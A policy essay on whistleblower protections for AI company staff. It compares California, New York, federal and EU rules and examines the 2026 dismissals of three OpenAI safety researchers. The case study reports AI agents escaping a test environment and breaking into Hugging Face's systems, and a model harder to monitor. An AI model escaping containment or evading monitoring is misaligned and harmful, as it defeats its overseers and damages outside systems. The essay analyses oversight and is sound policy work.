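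Outsiders do not yet know how often people have used the law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year, but the individual reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. One sign of the law's influence is that OpenAI's longer policy, which names the attorney general as a possible recipient of reports, appeared in the month SB 53 took effect.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety signed in December 2025, contains no whistleblower protection. AI company staff in the state rely instead on section 740 of its Labor Law, which since 2022 has protected employees, former employees and contractors in every industry. It covers reports of activity that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The engineer would therefore have a good claim in New York, although whistleblowers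 must usually try to tell their employer before they go to a public body.

### The bills in Congress

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would extend something like New York's approach to the whole country. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of any security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, however small the likely harm. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI directors about the company's weak security is roughly the sort of report this last clause would protect, if directors count as people "working for the employer".

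The phrase "substantial and specific" limits which warnings are protected. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief dismissed after telling a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The judges looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. A general fear that AI is dangerous would fail that test. The engineer, who can name the model, the missing safeguard and the probable victims, has a much better chance of passing it.

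The words about an appropriate response are a problem, however. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and another nonprofit, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that this wording forces the whistleblower to show both a danger and a poor response to it, and lets the employer cite any response at all as a defence. The wording may also exclude the most useful report, the engineer's first warning to a manager, because the company has not yet had the chance to respond badly.

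Under the bill, people could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief in what they reported. Someone who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and, if it had made no final decision after 180 days, could sue in federal court before a jury. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and employers could not require arbitration first. The arbitration rule matters for public knowledge because arbitration is usually private.

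The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows it with the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. On 24 June, Grassley and his co-sponsor Chris Coons also submitted nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. (This amendment is separate from proposals to protect the staff of federal contractors generally.) The Congressional Record (2026) shows it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate had received it but not taken it up.

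Six members of the House released a third proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection for employees and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, with the same double back pay. It mentions no protection for reporting dangers that break no law, so the engineer would probably lose. This is odd because Jay Obernolte, who led the draft with Trahan, also sponsors the broader whistleblower bill in the House.

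The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that includes California's frontier safety law. Trahan's office, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), presents the draft as raising the leading state whistleblower rules to national standards. It might well do so for contractors in California and for staff outside safety teams. But a safety researcher in California could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that violates no rule. New York's section 740 should remain in force, since the draft exempts laws of general application.

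ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get through committee or the House. By August, one of its six backers was pressing for a September committee session on a bill called the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Public records show no sign that any of the three whistleblower proposals had become law by early December 2026, though the last clear evidence on each dates from the summer.

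### The European Union

The EU already had a general law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states implement through their own legislation. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive protects people who report breaches they learn of through work, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and job applicants. It also protects colleagues who help them. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

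Someone covered by the Directive may report internally or directly to the authorities. They may also go public if the authorities do not act within three months (six in some cases), or if the public is in imminent danger. Employers cannot use a confidentiality agreement to remove these rights, and an employer who punishes a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason.

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can submit reports and exchange messages with officials anonymously. For the channel's first eight months, most reports about the AI Act were not yet legally protected, so anonymity was the main safeguard.

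It is unclear whether European law would protect the engineer. The Directive covers breaches, not dangers as such, but it also covers conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so poor monitoring might well count as a breach. But the Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office but would have trouble using a European employment law against an American employer.

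| | SB 53 (California) | Section 740 (New York) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Whistleblower Directive (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Employees and contractors, including former employees | Employees and contractors, current and former | Almost anyone with a work connection |
| What | Breaches of SB 53, catastrophic dangers | Illegal acts, substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to substantial and specific dangers, security lapses | Breaches of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose |
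| To whom | Managers, attorney general, federal authorities | Managers, public bodies | Managers, agencies, Congress | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Remedy | Court orders, legal fees, remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Varies by country |
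| The engineer | No | Probably | Probably | Uncertain |

### What happened in other industries

The best evidence on whether such laws expose wrongdoing comes from research on corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Most of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

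Financial rewards seemed to make a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. The act applies most often in health care, where employees revealed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Job protection on its own looked weaker, since the share of frauds that employees revealed did not rise after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected staff of listed companies who reported fraud. The study includes only frauds that somebody caught. In later work, the same three economists estimated that about two-thirds of fraud goes undetected.

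Sarbanes-Oxley may have done little because so few people won. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage. Some complaints were surely weak, but Gitau and colleagues cite an objection from Grassley and another senator that officials had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries. California's narrow definition of "covered employee" could lead to similar dismissals.

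Later studies suggest that stronger incentives help. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers under the SEC's reward programme with companies that similar state laws already covered, and estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) examined what happened after court rulings made claims under the False Claims Act more or less attractive. Better incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government settled a larger share of them, whereas a surge in invented claims would have lowered that share. Two of those three researchers also found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to regulators when states raised unemployment benefits. This supports the modest scheme, discussed in EA, of covering a whistleblower's lost salary.

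None of the AI measures offers a reward, and it is hard to see how one could reward the engineer's report, because a danger that breaks no law produces no fine or recovery to share. These laws therefore have to rely on protection, which has a weaker record than rewards.

### How broad a law should be

Industry groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 as a whole, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, while Anthropic supported it. The better objections to broad whistleblower rules are more specific. If protection depends on lawbreaking, managers and staff know roughly which reports are protected. With a danger test, a jury may have to decide years later whether an engineer's fear was reasonable. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first, and the company might keep that person on rather than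 go to court. Achiam's worry about candour also applies, and teams may write less down.

Protecting reports can also expose secrets. California sends reports to an attorney general who must weigh trade secrets and security before passing them to other officials. The federal bill protects reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary considerably in how well they can judge a technical claim or keep it confidential. This is a good argument for naming fewer recipients, but a weaker one for excluding reports of dangers that break no law. Government employees have worked under the danger standard for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe or accepted every vague fear. The False Claims Act studies are also mildly reassuring about false reports, although bringing a fraud suit takes far more effort than emailing a concern.

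The bill's supporters think it is still too narrow. Gitau and colleagues point out that its remedies do not mention equity. They cite self-reported median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested shares. The bill also does not address visas. An employer could let a foreign employee's sponsorship lapse, and winning a case two years later would be little help to someone who had already had to leave the country, as Mac Aulay did after the split at Alameda.

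Gitau and colleagues want to ban silencing contracts, as the SEC's rules do, because voiding a contract after a report does not help people who believe it binds them and so never report. They also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, as California's general employment law already does. This would help honest reporters who have little proof, but it would also make failing employees more tempted to file a report before they are punished.

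They would also protect whistleblowers who go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. This is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter and, like that principle, leaves unclear what counts as an adequate response. The EU's fixed deadline settles part of that question, and a court could apply it without understanding the technology.

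The last large gap concerns outside evaluators. An organisation such as METR may test a model under an agreement with the company that built it, and its staff can see whether the company reports the results honestly. The federal bill would not protect them from that company, because they are not its employees and often not its contractors. The American measures also do not clearly protect an employee who takes a concern to such an organisation instead of to a manager or an official, which is relevant to the dismissals of autumn 2026.

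## The resignation and dismissals of autumn 2026

None of the American AI measures clearly protects someone who takes a concern straight to the public, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, where he had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He posted his reasons on X, and the post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

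### A warning that revealed no secrets

Coxon accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) says he complained of irresponsible development. Both articles present his complaint as a judgement by someone well placed to make it, rather than as the release of a document or the exposure of a hidden incident. Outsiders arguably learned more from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). He said that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there and had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

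The News International reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same federal AI safety bill. President Trump had largely dismissed fears about AI as fearmongering. In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) expected his stance to bring him into conflict with Congress and the industry's leaders.

Some critics focused on Coxon himself. Bolt (2026) suggested in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall, that the resignation was more complicated than it had first looked. Motive matters more here than it would for a leaked document. A genuine test result is just as informative when someone with a grudge reveals it, but readers weighing an opinion have to judge the person who holds it. Giving up a job at Anthropic is some evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote,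 but sincere people can be wrong about how dangerous AI is. Hubinger's agreement adds a little support for Coxon's view, though two people from the same company may share the same mistakes.

A warning like this may not need a whistleblower law. Coxon had left, so Anthropic could not fire him, and someone who reveals nothing confidential doesn't break a confidentiality agreement. He mainly needed a contract that let him criticise the company and keep his vested equity. Anthropic had started removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements in 2024. A short law against such terms would secure the same freedom at every company, though it would not stop other employers from avoiding him.

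An employee who wants to say the same thing and keep their job is in a weaker position. American private employers can usually dismiss people for criticising them in public, so Hubinger was relying on Anthropic's tolerance. A law protecting every general opinion about AI would be hard to justify, since outsiders can get such opinions from people who have left. But if only people who quit can speak, the company loses an employee who might later have noticed something specific each time someone gives a warning.

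### OpenAI's account of the dismissals

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted that the first version of the newspaper's report named nobody, and that the newspaper later cited anonymous sources in identifying the three as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

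Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July breach, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after they published their own account, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. In the statement, reproduced in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It also told Fortune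 that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Later in October, the press reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026)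 said the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs.

### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They gave a separate explanation for each person.

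Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. He responded that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and "internal policies were being developed in real time". Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood.

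Balesni had been arranging commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch dangerous behaviour. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers said he worked with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

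Wang's case had nothing to do with outside groups. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes.

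The researchers also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They said they did not know who had leaked the information, and that the article had damaged their own efforts to agree limits with other companies. They had heard rumours that they had shared a memo from the board, but said nobody had raised this with them. According to Constantin, they say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

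Balesni infers that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests, but this fits Wang's explanation less well than the others. OpenAI could have been right about one of them and wrong about another. The Signal chats don't settle the matter. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood six days of access after the breach, so contact with someone at Redwood was not improper in itself. People turn on disappearing messages to protect their privacy as well as to hide leaks, and neither side can use deleted messages to prove its case.

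### Which protections would reach them

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect private disclosures of this kind. He was undecided about the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared.

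At least Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees under SB 53, California's frontier safety law, since assessing severe risks was close to the centre of their work. But both describe cooperating with outside experts, not reporting a broken rule or a catastrophic danger. Even if Korbak had told METR about such a danger, METR would have been the wrong recipient under the law because, although OpenAI had invited it in, it was neither a public authority nor a colleague with the power to fix the problem.

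Balesni might have a better claim because he also spoke to board members and executives. If he warned them that losing the ability to monitor models created a specific catastrophic danger, SB 53 might protect that warning, and OpenAI would then bear most of the burden of proof. But the letter describes him negotiating commitments, which is different from reporting a danger. Wang's explanation involves no report, so she would have to point to another concern she had raised.

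The proposed federal whistleblower bill has the same gap. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against people who report concerns, but does not specify how much an employee may tell an evaluator during ordinary work. The "Right to Warn" letter came closest to addressing this by asking for an independent organisation to receive reports, though through an anonymous process rather than in private chats.

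Bullock has good reason to be cautious. A law that protected disclosures to any safety group would let employees choose who receives a company's secrets, and some of those groups might have poor security. A narrower rule could protect what an employee tells a company-appointed evaluator about the matter under evaluation. This would cover most of what Korbak describes, though not chats with a researcher elsewhere. It would expose few secrets because the company would already have chosen the recipient and could set confidentiality terms.

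In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) argues that voluntary promises are not enough. On 12 September, Sam Altman had said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. The timing is awkward for OpenAI. A company can consistently welcome evaluators through an agreed channel and punish staff who share secrets outside it, but by the researchers' account, OpenAI was still working out what the agreed channel allowed.

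### Telling retaliation from discipline

People who investigate a company's failures are likely to annoy its managers, and they also handle some of its most sensitive information. Retaliation and ordinary discipline for breaking information rules will therefore often affect the same people. An employer may refuse to give details because it has something to hide, or because they are confidential or private. Dismissed employees have reason to prefer an explanation that reflects well on them. So an outsider who knows only that a safety researcher lost a job after a dispute should become more suspicious of retaliation, but not very confident that it occurred.

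The dispute over the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 has a clear starting point, the executive's objection to a product launch a few weeks earlier. In October, however, there was no single report from which to measure the delay. Even the 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose would not help someone who cannot point to a report.

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved an alleged leak to outside researchers and a dispute about the real reason. Repeated cases add some weight to the suspicion, but outsiders mostly hear about contested dismissals. They don't know how many OpenAI employees who had never raised a concern were fired for similar breaches.

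That comparison would be the most useful evidence. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if staff outside the safety teams had kept their jobs after using disappearing messages with outsiders or opening an executive's email by mistake. It would look stronger if the company had regularly dismissed people for the same conduct. The dated text of each rule would show whether it existed when the researchers supposedly broke it. Records of how the inquiry began could show whether managers were looking for the source of a leak or had become unhappy with what METR was learning. An independent reviewer would also need to see what the three had shared.

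Very little of this is public. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce internal messages, and a board committee could commission an inquiry and publish its findings, leaving out confidential information. The company holds most of the records, so it would be unreasonable to ask the dismissed researchers to prove their innocence.

### The lawmakers' letter

Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the dismissals outrageous as soon as the news broke, and wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people for sharing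 safety information, and to maintain a pause on the company's most capable models until there was independent oversight.

These are good questions, although the lawmakers could also have asked about employees who broke the same rules and kept their jobs. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the deadline. It had replied to an August letter led by Casar about security failures, but his office, in an undated statement, called that reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he requested. A letter from members of Congress does not compel an answer. California's attorney general had more power when he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October, but his inquiry concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks, not the dismissals.

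The lawmakers also raised OpenAI's failure to act on earlier warnings. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered Casar in August.

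If the newspaper's account is right, this is the most important of the autumn's disclosures for anyone trying to judge OpenAI from outside. The two employees raised a specific and relevant concern with the people who could act on it, as most whistleblower policies encourage. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build monitors after an incident have a good idea what to look for, so the result may overstate how well the monitors work, but it suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI time to intervene. Protection from retaliation would not have made the executives listen, and outsiders learned of the warnings only after the damage had occurred.

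### Fear and secrecy

Korbak and colleagues argued in their letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They wrote that if conduct that was normal one month could end a career the next, everyone had to guess what was allowed. This account of a chilling effect is plausible, but it comes from former employees with a stake in the dispute. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that many staff had felt free to take a public position. A sharp fall in signatures on later petitions, or in the number of staff working with outside researchers, would be better evidence of fear than the letter alone.

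OpenAI has good reason to guard some secrets. A leaked model design could help competitors or hostile governments, and a company can't assume that every leak is well-intentioned. That autumn the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the press reports don't connect the case to the three researchers. The researchers thought the leak about Astra had done harm.

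But companies can often disclose a danger without disclosing the design that causes it. Koch notes that OpenAI has said in its own publications that Astra is harder to monitor, which informs outsiders of a serious safety problem without revealing how to build the model. OpenAI could likewise publish its rules on which subjects staff may discuss with outside evaluators, who must approve discussion of other subjects, and whether staff may use disappearing messages. The researchers asked for such clear rules. Publishing them would reveal no model designs, and staff who knew the limits would have less reason to avoid evaluators altogether.
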